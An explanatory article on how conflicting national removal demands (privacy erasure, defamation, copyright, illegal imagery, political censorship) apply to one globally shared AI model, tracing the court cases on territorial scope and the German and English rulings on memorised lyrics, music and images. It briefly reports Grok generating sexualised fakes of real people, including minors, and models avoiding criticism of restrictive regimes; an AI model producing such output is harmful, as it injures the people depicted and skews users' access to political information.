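# Conflicting content-removal demands from different countries on one global AI model

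## What does a removal demand ask of an AI developer?

A removal demand is an order or request that an AI developer delete content or stop producing it. Individuals, companies, courts, regulators and governments all make such demands. The demands conflict because large developers offer one model in many countries, and those countries have different laws on privacy, reputation, copyright and political speech. Users in Paris and Chicago use the same model, but French law may forbid an answer that American law allows.

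Internet companies have dealt with government removal demands for years. Maynard's *Transparency Data* charts requests to remove content from Google across 160 countries and 42 products. Such demands are newer for AI developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and online safety, that it had received no orders from member states. In August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of global turnover, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The duties include removing illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in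 the EU over the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

### Training, weights and retrieval

A language model writes by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model finishing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ...". Its early guesses are close to random. Training improves them over millions of sentences by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs.

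Training an AI model usually has two stages, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Pre-training builds a general model from general-purpose data. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to specialize it or give it a particular behavior. The legal assistant CoCounsel, for instance, was made by fine-tuning a model on about 30,000 legal questions. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This cost largely explains why developers do not train a separate model for each country or a new one for each complaint.

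Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches the web or a database after the user asks a question, and the model writes its answer from the results. A chatbot with retrieval can therefore tell a user about an article that was not in its training data. Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* notes that the US Copyright Office thinks retrieval-augmented generation needs separate consideration from training.

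### Where the content sits

According to Jenner & Block's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*, the Copyright Office finds that there may be copies of a work in the training data, the retrieved material, the outputs and, in some cases, the weights. Personal information may also be in the conversations that the developer stores.

Training data are files, which a developer can search and edit much as it would a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this holds only before training. Finding one person in the files can still be hard. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, tells developers who collect web pages to keep the addresses so that people can learn where their data came from (*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights*, 2024). Deleting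 a file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, but keeps the item out of the next one. Because developers train one model for all countries from the same files, an item deleted at one country's request is left out of the next model everywhere.

A model's weights contain no separate entry for each training item that a developer could delete. As CNIL explains, each item's contribution is spread across the weights, and a developer generally cannot tell which ones correspond to a particular person. The dependable way to remove an item is to delete it from the training files and train a new model. Unlearning, which edits the trained weights instead, is still largely a research subject. CNIL wants developers to consider retraining wherever the burden is proportionate, and lets them collect requests and retrain periodically. Its later guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise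 of data subjects' rights*, refers to "unprecedented difficulties" and allows cost to be considered. Even retraining may not prevent similar output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. It is disputed whether weights "hold" an item at all, and OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of their training data. Either way, users in every country draw on the same weights, so a change made for one country affects users in all of them.

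Retrieval sources mostly belong to someone else. A developer can remove a newspaper article from its search index or stop its system from fetching it, but the article stays on the newspaper's site. The developer can also limit either measure to users in one country. Training and retrieval are separate even when pages are collected. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) describes one OpenAI crawler that gathers pages for training and another that serves ChatGPT's search. A publisher that blocks the training crawler may still appear in answers through search.

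A model generates outputs only on request, so the developer cannot delete them in advance and can only suppress them with filters, instructions or trained refusals. This suppression can vary by the user's country. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI plans to adapt the global ChatGPT to local content law in the United Arab Emirates and to tell users when a restriction applies. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes respect for local laws as part of making AI locally relevant. Bogen and colleagues doubt that any filter will comply perfectly with the law.

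Stored conversations are ordinary account records. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) includes among these records prompts, chat histories and whatever the company has inferred about the user. Deleting them affects one account and does not change the model. Governments often ask to see them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 requests for content and 620 for other user data in the first half of 2026.

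A person who wants their personal data removed from all five places cannot do it with a single request. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* describes separate requests in OpenAI's privacy portal for deleting an account, keeping one's content out of training, and removing personal data from responses.

### Who demands what

| Kind of demand | Who usually issues it | What it asks for |
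| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy erasure | The person concerned, then a data protection authority or a court | Deletion of personal data, or an end to its appearance in answers |
| Defamation | The person or company whose reputation suffers, through a court | An end to a false and damaging statement, often with compensation |
| Copyright | Authors, publishers and other rights holders, through a court | An end to unlicensed copying, sometimes deletion of the copies |
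| Illegal imagery | Regulators and prosecutors | An end to the making of child abuse images, or of sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Political censorship | Governments and their agencies | Silence on a topic, or on criticism of leaders |

The main legal basis for erasure is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has exceptions for freedom of expression and research in the public interest, among others, as Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025) explain in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*. The United States has no federal equivalent, but a 2024 California law extends deletion rights to AI systems that can output personal information. What a developer calls erasure may only suppress the information. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises successful applicants that the information will stop appearing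 in ChatGPT's responses, but makes no promise about the model's weights.

Defamation demands differ from others because the model can invent the offending statement, which leaves no source to delete. The Indian news agency ANI, for example, complained that ChatGPT had attributed fabricated statements to it, according to a legal commentary published by Chambers.

ANI's main complaint was about copyright. According to the law firm CMS, the agency asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or in any way using its works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to the agency's published material. This single application covered training data, weights, outputs and retrieval. In July 2026 the court refused a temporary injunction, though the main suit continues. The court found no evidence at that stage that the model had memorised ANI's articles, and it considered the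 training probably covered by an Indian copyright exception.

Demands about illegal imagery often target a model's ability to produce it rather than individual images. When Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised fakes of real people, including minors, French prosecutors opened an inquiry, and regulators in the UK, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and India put pressure on X. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that removing individual images cannot keep up while the tool keeps making new ones. It also observes that regulators moved fast because hardly anyone disputes the harm. For the same reason, countries rarely conflict over this kind of imagery.

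Countries agree least on political censorship. Some governments go beyond removal demands and block AI services outright. Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* names Russia, Turkey and China. National speech laws may also affect models without a publicly visible order. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from five developers and found them significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression.

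### Hiding a link and changing an answer

Older removal practices developed around content with a specific location, such as a web page or a post. A search engine keeps an index that maps words to documents, and it can delete or hide an entry without changing the document. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist pages under Europe's right to be forgotten, 84% of them from private individuals. Each applicant submits specific web addresses and names the country concerned. Hosting companies work in a similar way. Automattic's *Government Takedown Demands* says that a request to WordPress.com must clearly identify the content, and that the company cannot process vague requests. A social network can also hide a post in one country and leave it visible in others.

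A removal demand can't identify a model's output by a fixed address such as a URL, because the model composes a new answer each time and may word it differently. A complainant can send the developer a link to a chat, but blocking that exact text would achieve very little because the chat is only one sample of what the model might say. The complainant therefore has to describe the target by its meaning, such as any text linking a particular person to a particular event, and somebody then has to decide which paraphrases, translations and hints the demand covers.

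Lawyers had asked whether a service that synthesises answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) concluded that it does, some months before the Commission did. Hajdari writes that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and relied partly on its ability to search the web. Removing a link still works for web search results, but it does not affect what the model can produce from its weights alone.

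### One old conviction, three countries

In a hypothetical case, an EU court convicted an accountant of fraud twenty years ago. The conviction is a matter of fact, and the sentence ended long ago. The accountant now asks an AI developer to erase information about the conviction. An American newspaper covered the trial and keeps its report online. The fraud also involved a company with ties to a minister in a third country, whose government wants all mention of the affair suppressed.

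Defamation law offers the accountant little help because the story is true. The erasure request could succeed, but the outcome is hard to predict. OpenAI weighs factors including the time since a conviction, the person's public or professional role and the public interest in the information. Google's delisting record is an unclear guide because an accountant's fraud arguably fits three categories with different approval rates. Staufer places "crime" among the categories with high rates (48.2 to 96.8%), and professional information and "wrongdoing" among those with low rates (3.4 to 34.4%).

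The newspaper's report may be in the training data, and the model may have learned about the affair from it. Either way, the search tool can fetch the report today, and the report will stay on the newspaper's site even if the developer grants the request. The accountant wants one name separated from one conviction, while the third government also wants the company, the minister and the trial removed.

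### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose an EU authority upholds the accountant's request and tells the developer to keep the conviction out of answers in the EU. American law allows the newspaper's report and allows a chatbot to repeat it, but does not require a chatbot to do so. The developer can therefore leave the conviction out for users in the EU and mention it to users in the US without breaking either law. Following each country's rule for the users in that country is called territorial compliance. It satisfies both countries' laws whenever one forbids what the other merely allows, because the two rules concern different audiences.

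A developer can comply with a European order to remove a conviction without affecting Americans only if the order applies just within Europe and concerns what users see. If the authority wanted the conviction removed from the weights, the developer would have to edit the model everyone shares, because it has no separate European copy, and Americans would lose the fact too. Neither this edit nor withholding the fact from users everywhere would break American law. Withholding it everywhere may well be cheaper, and a cautious developer has some reason to choose it.

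If the third government orders suppression for every user in the world, blocking the affair only in its own territory no longer satisfies the order, and the United States protects the reporting. The developer's options depend on the form of that protection. If American courts would merely refuse to enforce the foreign order, the developer may still lawfully obey it, though its American users would lose access to the information. If American law forbade the developer to obey, it could not satisfy both countries. Courts have disagreed about when an order may apply abroad at all. Critics of harmful AI content, as well as censors, have called for worldwide limits. Just Security wanted X to restrict Grok everywhere because a fake made in a permissive country can circulate in Britain within minutes.

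Territorial compliance fails when one country's law requires a developer to delete a file and another's requires it to keep that file. OpenAI told the Delhi court in January 2025 that it faced this conflict. ANI wanted its data deleted, but OpenAI said American litigation obliged it to "preserve, and not delete" the training data, as BOOM's *ANI's Copyright Dispute Exceeds Indian Jurisdiction, OpenAI Tells Court* (2025) reports. The court has not yet forced OpenAI to choose, because it refused the temporary injunction and, as European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) notes, has not decided the case as a whole.

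The same could happen in the accountant's case. Suppose the newspaper sues the developer in the US for copying its articles, and the court orders the developer to preserve its training files as evidence. Those files include the trial report, from which an EU authority has just ordered the developer to erase the accountant's data. Even if the developer hides the file from users in every country, it will not have erased the data.

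## How far does one country's order reach?

An EU authority's order in the accountant's case might cover users everywhere or only those in Europe. The area in which the content must be unavailable is the order's territorial scope. Scope is separate from a court's power over a company. A court in Vancouver has power over Google because Google does business in British Columbia, but it must still decide whether Google has to hide a website from Canadians or from everyone. Most of the law on scope comes from disputes with search engines and social networks.

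### Europe permits worldwide orders without requiring them

The leading European case began in May 2015, when CNIL, the French regulator, told Google to remove a link from every version of its search engine whenever it granted a person's request to delist it. Google removed such links only from its versions for EU countries. It later offered to hide the links from anyone whose internet address indicated they were in that person's country, whichever version they used. CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000. Google challenged the fine in France's highest administrative court, which referred the question of scope to the EU's top court.

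In *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés*, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with CNIL that worldwide delisting would protect people fully, because a link opened outside the EU can still harm a person inside it. The EU legislature could therefore have required worldwide delisting, but the court found no sign that it had. Many countries have no right to delisting, and they balance privacy against access to information differently. The GDPR gives European regulators a procedure for agreeing on that balance with each other, but not with the rest of the world. Google therefore had to delist in all member states, but not worldwide. It also had to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links, a standard that allows for some evasion.

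The judges added that EU law does not forbid worldwide delisting either. A national regulator or court may order it after weighing the two rights by its own country's standards. So the accountant could ask a French authority for a worldwide order, though EU law would not entitle them to one.

Nine days later, in October 2019, the same court decided a defamation case. A Facebook user had shared an article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leader of the Austrian Greens, with a comment calling her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf" (Daskal, 2019, *Speech Across Borders*). Facebook did not delete the comment when she asked. A Vienna court ordered the company to stop publishing her photograph with that text or with words of equivalent meaning, and Facebook blocked the post in Austria only. Austria's Supreme Court then asked whether EU law allowed such an order to cover other users' copies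 and reworded versions, and to apply worldwide.

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered yes on all three points, with conditions. The directive governing these orders set no territorial limit, so it did not stop a national court from ordering worldwide removal "within the framework of the relevant international law". The judges did not explain what international law permits. Daskal considers this the most troubling of the four cases she examines, and fears that national courts could become global censors.

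The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, gives national authorities more guidance. Under Article 9, an order against specific illegal content may extend only as far as strictly necessary to achieve its objective. The authority must take account of EU fundamental rights and, where relevant, general principles of international law. The Act's preamble adds that an order should normally take effect only in the issuing country, unless the content is illegal under EU law or the rights at stake require a wider scope. An authority can still issue a worldwide order, but it needs a reason. Under Article 9, the authority should also help the company find the content, for instance by giving exact web addresses, which a model's answers do not have.

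### Canada's worldwide order and the American reply

In the Canadian case, Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, accused its distributor, Datalink, of using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored several court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from the results on google.ca, its Canadian site, but Datalink moved the material to new pages. In June 2014, a British Columbia judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide until the end of the trial.

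In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. The majority held that a court with power over a company may restrain its conduct anywhere in the world when this is necessary to make the order effective. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removing the sites only from Canadian users' results would have left most of the harm in place. The majority added that Google had to act only where it controlled its search engine, not around the world, and that Google admitted it could do this easily.

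Google also invoked comity, the restraint courts show towards the laws and interests of other states. The majority called this objection theoretical. Google had conceded that most countries would regard the sale of pirated products as wrong, and it could ask for a change to the order if it had evidence that compliance would break another country's law. The two dissenting judges agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have done so, because Google was not a party to the dispute and the supposedly temporary order gave Equustek so much that the company had little reason to go to trial.

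Google sued in California less than a month after losing in Canada, and Equustek did not defend the case. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, and it made the ruling final that December. Judge Edward Davila relied on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Datalink had supplied the content of its websites, and the Canadian order treated Google as the publisher of that content by penalising it for failing to remove the sites. The judge did not decide whether the order also violated comity or the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They're Both Wrong* mistakenly lists comity among the grounds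 for the ruling.

Google took the American ruling to the Supreme Court of British Columbia and asked it to lift the Canadian order. The court refused in *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018). No American law required Google to list Datalink's websites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. This would have been different if Datalink had won an American order forcing Google to link to them. The judge reasoned that Google had lost a choice, but that injunctions often take away choices the law would otherwise allow. Google also argued that a Canada-only block would now work better, because its results followed the user's location by default instead of the web address the user typed. The judge called this "at best, a partial answer", because most of the buyers were outside Canada.

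Under this reasoning, a foreign law protects a company from a worldwide order only if it compels the company to publish, and few laws do. *Here, There, or Everywhere?* (Solow-Niederman, Careaga Franco et al., 2017) sorted court and regulatory decisions on removal demands from January 2014 to February 2017 by their geographic scope and by how much countries agreed about the content. It found no case in which one country required publication of what another prohibited. It left out states that censor without a regular legal process, so the result does not cover the harshest political censorship. Still, it suggests that a company can usually obey a worldwide order without breaking another country's law. Users abroad lose the content and have no say in the case.

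### Two orders against X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church during a live-streamed service. The next day the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent the social network X a notice requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the video from 65 web addresses. Meta and Reddit deleted the posts that the regulator identified on their services, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X blocked its posts only for users in Australia. Both sides accepted that Australians could still watch the video through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, according to UTS's *Bishop video*.

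In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary injunction against X but refused on 13 May to extend it. Justice Kennett accepted that X could reasonably and lawfully have removed all 65 posts, according to The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. But he said this was not the test. He was concerned about how enforcing such a broad notice would affect relations between nations, and he expected other countries to ignore or disparage it.

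Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* interprets it as holding that geoblocking, which restricts content only for users who appear to be in a given country, is a reasonable step. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* stresses that the decision was interim and left the meaning of "all reasonable steps" open. The commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, so the court never made a final ruling.

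X responded the same way in Canada and lost. In 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X and other services to remove an intimate image of a woman that had been shared without her consent. X blocked the image for Canadian users but left it visible elsewhere, and the tribunal fined it about $72,000, according to Techdirt. Regehr, the tribunal member who heard the case, said X had been ordered to remove the image and had done "something less". X also questioned whether the province had the constitutional power to demand worldwide removal, but Regehr had no authority to consider that argument. The decision therefore deals more with whether X obeyed the order than with whether a provincial tribunal may regulate what people see in other countries.

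The wording explains part of the difference between the two outcomes. A duty to take reasonable steps for the benefit of Australian users allows geoblocking, but an order to remove an image does not. The content also differs. The woman in the Canadian case could be harmed by a viewer in any country, whereas the Australian regulator was trying to protect viewers in Australia.

Meta says in *Global restrictions* that formal demands for worldwide removal are uncommon, and that it strongly opposes them and pursues all available appeals. But companies remove a great deal of content worldwide by choice. Meta considers restricting content country by country only when it breaks a local law but complies with Meta's own rules. Daskal points out that Meta's rules apply to all its users, so a company that objects to one country's global censorship may already be enforcing its own standards everywhere.

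### Choosing the scope

The argument for a worldwide order is strongest when the harm does not depend on where the viewer is. An intimate image can humiliate its subject when a stranger in another country sees it, and a seller of stolen designs can ruin a competitor by selling to customers abroad. Even a national block that works perfectly would not prevent these harms. Supporters of worldwide orders also argue that local blocks are easy to evade, but this argument is weaker because it applies to almost every national restriction on the internet.

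*Global content orders* (Svantesson, 2024), written days before the Australian ruling, compares a geoblock to a locked door, which is still locked even if someone with the right tools can break it open. Australians determined enough to use a VPN would also have found the stabbing video on other sites, so worldwide removal from X would have achieved little more than the geoblock. Svantesson saw no free-speech value in the footage and thought X should have deleted it voluntarily, but he did not think this gave a court the right to decide for viewers in other countries. Techdirt draws the same distinction about the Canadian image.

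The main objection to worldwide orders is that the strictest law would govern everyone. Pakistan punishes insults to the Prophet Muhammad, and Chinese censors have suppressed comparisons of Xi Jinping with Winnie the Pooh. Svantesson asks what would be left online if every country could impose its prohibitions worldwide. Australians who want their courts to control what foreigners see must consider whether they would accept the same from foreign courts. But a rule that allowed only local orders would also have a drawback, because one permissive country could keep an intimate image available to most of the world.

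Daskal sets out a middle position between a presumption of worldwide removal and strict geographical limits. Courts would restrict content locally by default, but could go further if they had a sufficiently strong reason. She accepts that worldwide removal is sometimes critical to protecting important interests, but warns that using it routinely would force one standard on everyone.

Svantesson also treats local scope as the default, and offers ten principles for deciding when to depart from it. In cases about speech, he would give legitimacy more weight than efficiency. He thinks a court has a stronger case for a worldwide order when the dispute and the parties have strong connections to its country, and a weaker one when the order is against a foreign company, particularly one that is not a party to the dispute or has done nothing wrong. This counts against the order in Equustek, because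 the judge who made it called Google an innocent bystander. A court should also consider the order's effect on people abroad, its cost and duration, whether a milder measure would work, and what would happen if every country adopted the same approach, a test he calls scalability.

His most practical suggestion is to ask whether a reasonable person would mind a random stranger seeing the content. Most people would mind if it were a sexual image or confidential details that a thief could use. Information about someone's past financial troubles matters mainly when the reader knows the person or might deal with them, and the accountant's conviction is closer to this case. Potential clients in Europe may care about it, but few readers in Chicago will meet the accountant, so suppression in Europe would address most of the harm. If the accountant moved to Chicago, the argument for a wider order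 would be stronger. The third government's demand fails the scalability test, because if every government could hide its ministers' scandals worldwide, nobody could read about any of them.

### Where is an AI answer?

A model may run on a server in Virginia and answer a question from a reader in Lyon, under rules that the developer's staff set in San Francisco. An order that applies "in France" could refer to the location of the reader, the server, the staff or the person the answer describes.

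The reader's location is the most natural basis for deciding how far an order about outputs reaches. The European delisting case concerned searches from EU territory, and the Australian case concerned users in Australia. Neither depended on where the company kept its computers. Under this approach, a developer cannot avoid a French order by generating answers for readers in France on servers in Virginia. But it needs to know where its readers are, which is harder when they use the model through another company's app. The developer may see only a request from that company's server, which could be in a third country.

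Other kinds of law determine their reach differently. Copyright law generally applies based on where someone made a copy, so the location of the training or of the server may matter. The scope of a data protection order can depend on whose data a company handles. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Such an order restricts whose data the developer may use, but does not specify what the model may tell readers elsewhere about a person in Italy.

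The Canadian majority emphasized where Google controls its search engine. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, they could treat a worldwide change to a shared model as a single local act, because a developer can make the change from one office. But the majority also relied on how little the order burdened Google, which only had to remove some websites from its results. Retraining a leading model, or editing its weights without damaging its other answers, is a much greater burden. A court that adopted the reasoning about control but ignored the burden would underestimate what its order required.

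The older cases also concern content that other people wrote. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an order may cover reworded versions of a defamatory statement only if it identifies specific elements, such as the person's name, and does not require the company to assess each version independently. Facebook could search stored posts for those elements with automated tools, but a chatbot's developer would have to filter each new answer by its meaning. The court was also interpreting rules for companies that store users' posts, and courts might not extend the same protection to a developer whose own model wrote the statement.

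The same difference weakens the American precedent for AI developers. Google won in California partly because Datalink, not Google, had provided the information. A developer could make that argument about links in ChatGPT's search results, but would have more difficulty making it about a sentence the model composed. It might then have to rely on a First Amendment argument, which Judge Davila did not rule on.

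### What a territorial order can change

An order limited to France can work for outputs, retrieval and stored conversations, because a developer can change each of these only for French users.

The closest precedent for suppressing answers by country is the French delisting case. Google's national versions shared databases and an index, much as users in different countries share a model's weights. The French court that referred the case treated the whole search engine as a single act of data processing, which brought all of it under French law. Even so, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to change only the results it showed to users in the EU. By analogy, a developer could be subject to EU law for its entire model and still comply with a delisting-style order by applying a refusal layer (filters or instructions that stop certain answers) only to users in the EU.

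The model uses the same training files and weights in every country, so removing information about the accountant from either would affect users elsewhere, even if a French authority limited its order to France. If suppressing the information in France would protect the accountant enough, the developer could argue that removal goes beyond what is strictly necessary.

The authority could reasonably reply that the GDPR covers data processing connected with a company's European establishment, "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". If a company unlawfully keeps a European's medical file on an American server, a European regulator can order it to delete the file, and few people would call that worldwide censorship. The delisting case was about links to pages that other people had published, whereas an order to erase data from a model would concern data the developer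 itself holds. Any loss to American users would be a side effect of the deletion.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the weights contain the accountant's data. If they do, a European erasure order could lawfully require a change that affects every country. If they don't, there is nothing in the weights to erase, though the authority can still act against the training files and the answers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in favour of the German music rights society GEMA, finding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

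## Do the model's weights count as holding the content?

If a court finds that a model's weights contain a copy of song lyrics, it can treat keeping the model as unlawful in itself, even if no user ever sees the lyrics. In that case, filtering the model's answers would not be enough, because the copy would still be in the weights. The developer would have to remove the lyrics from the weights, which changes the model for users everywhere, get permission to keep them, or move the model off computers in that country. If the weights hold no copy, a filter for users in that country may be enough.

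Copyright and data protection law apply different tests. Copyright protects a particular wording or melody, so a claimant has to show that the model has copied it. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, however a model words it. The weights could therefore hold information about the accountant's conviction without holding any sentence from the newspaper's report.

### How weights can contain a text

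Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the system picks one, usually with some randomness. The chance of producing a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model will produce the passage in about 60% of attempts. At 90% it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 50% practically never.

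Memorisation is therefore a matter of degree, and a court can't determine from the arithmetic where to draw the line. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. A model could then contain one song and not another, so a claimant would have to prove that it contains each work. Lemley and Cooper find this test unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current US law. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of the cases they discuss.

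### The lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce.

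The Munich court compared the lyrics with the outputs and ruled out a coincidental match because the texts were too long and complex. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also noted that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were "often close to 100%". The model held the lyrics as probability values rather than readable text, but this made no difference to the court because EU law defines reproduction broadly.

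Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court accepted curated screenshots as proof of storage and was too impressed by prompts that only looked simple. The objection is partly right, because successful attempts shown without the failures don't establish how readily the model produces a song. But no model produces a full verse by luck, so unless the prompt or a web search supplied the words, they came from the weights.

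OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically, unless the rights holder has opted out. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court applied the exception to the copies developers make while assembling training data, but not to training the model itself. The memorised lyrics were not used for further analysis and stayed in the finished model. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* adds that the copy was neither temporary nor limited to what the mining strictly required.

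The injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells. The court also awarded damages and ordered OpenAI to disclose information, but rejected a claim that garbled lyrics attributed to the songwriters had violated their personality rights.

The ban on storage depends on where the servers are. OpenAI could apparently satisfy it by answering German users from a data centre in another country, with the weights unchanged, and satisfy the ban on outputs with a filter for Germany. So although the court found that the model contains copies, its ruling did not amount to an order to change the shared model. Moving the servers may only postpone the problem, because the court applied a reproduction right that EU law harmonises, and a French or Irish court could reach the same conclusion about servers in its own country. The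 case is now before the Munich Court of Appeals, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

### GEMA v Suno

The same Munich chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose service turns short prompts into songs. The case concerned the music, but not the lyrics, of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law reports that GEMA gave the service only the lyrics, the title and a style, and repeated each identical prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data, and that GEMA's 338 prompts had provoked the outputs' resemblance to the songs.

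The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only six songs, not all the training data. They reasoned that the same lyrics could be set to entirely different music, so a matching melody must have come from the model. In their view, repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model either, because the probabilities stay the same each time. They considered one matching output per song enough.

That reasoning shows that the melody is in the weights in some form, but it is weaker proof that users can readily extract it, since 176 attempts will turn up rarer matches than one attempt. A court using Lemley and Cooper's test might well decide that a song so hard to extract is not in the model. The Munich court also relaxed its standard. In the OpenAI case it had described the lyrics as copied completely, but it now held that an inexact copy can infringe. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards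 detail that listeners don't notice.

The court again accepted that the text and data mining exception covers analysis but not memorisation. It added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Suno also lacked lawful access to the recordings because it had bypassed YouTube's download restriction to get them.

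The court banned four acts, and they place very different demands on a shared model:

| Banned act | Country and law | What would probably satisfy the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the songs for training | United States, under US law | Training future models without them |
| Keeping the memorised songs in the model | Germany, under German law | Moving the model off German servers, or removing the songs from the weights |
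| Offering the model to users | Germany, under German law | Removing the songs, withdrawing the model from Germany, or perhaps a reliable filter |
| Producing the songs as outputs | Germany, under German law | A filter for users in Germany |

A licence would satisfy all four, and GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* shows that the society wants licences and payment. This sets copyright apart from most other removal demands, such as the accountant's over the conviction, which are not about payment.

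Moving the servers abroad would not avoid the ban on offering the model, because the court held that Suno infringes as soon as it gives German users access to a model that holds the songs, even if nobody retrieves them. A developer could argue that a dependable filter means the songs are no longer available for retrieval. The court's reasoning leaves some room for this argument, because it held Suno directly liable on the basis that the model had memorised the songs and that they also appeared in response to open-ended prompts.

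The American part of the ruling has no direct precedent. The court relied on a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and then applied US law itself. It rejected fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, but did not decide whether the weights are copies under US law or say whether an American court would enforce the ban. Suno could not repeat Google's winning argument from the Equustek case, because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property claims. It could still raise other objections to a German court's view of American law. The judgment was open to appeal.

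### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

One week before the Munich lyrics ruling, the English High Court decided a case that many lawyers contrast with it. Getty Images, which owns a large photo library, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It had abandoned its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

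The main remaining copyright claim was about importing. UK law forbids a company to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". This can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model's weights in the UK would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On this argument, it did not matter whether the finished weights contained any photographs.

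*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so the rule on infringing copies could apply to a downloaded model. But an infringing copy must be a copy, and a model that has never stored or reproduced the photographs is not one, even if its developer copied them while making it.

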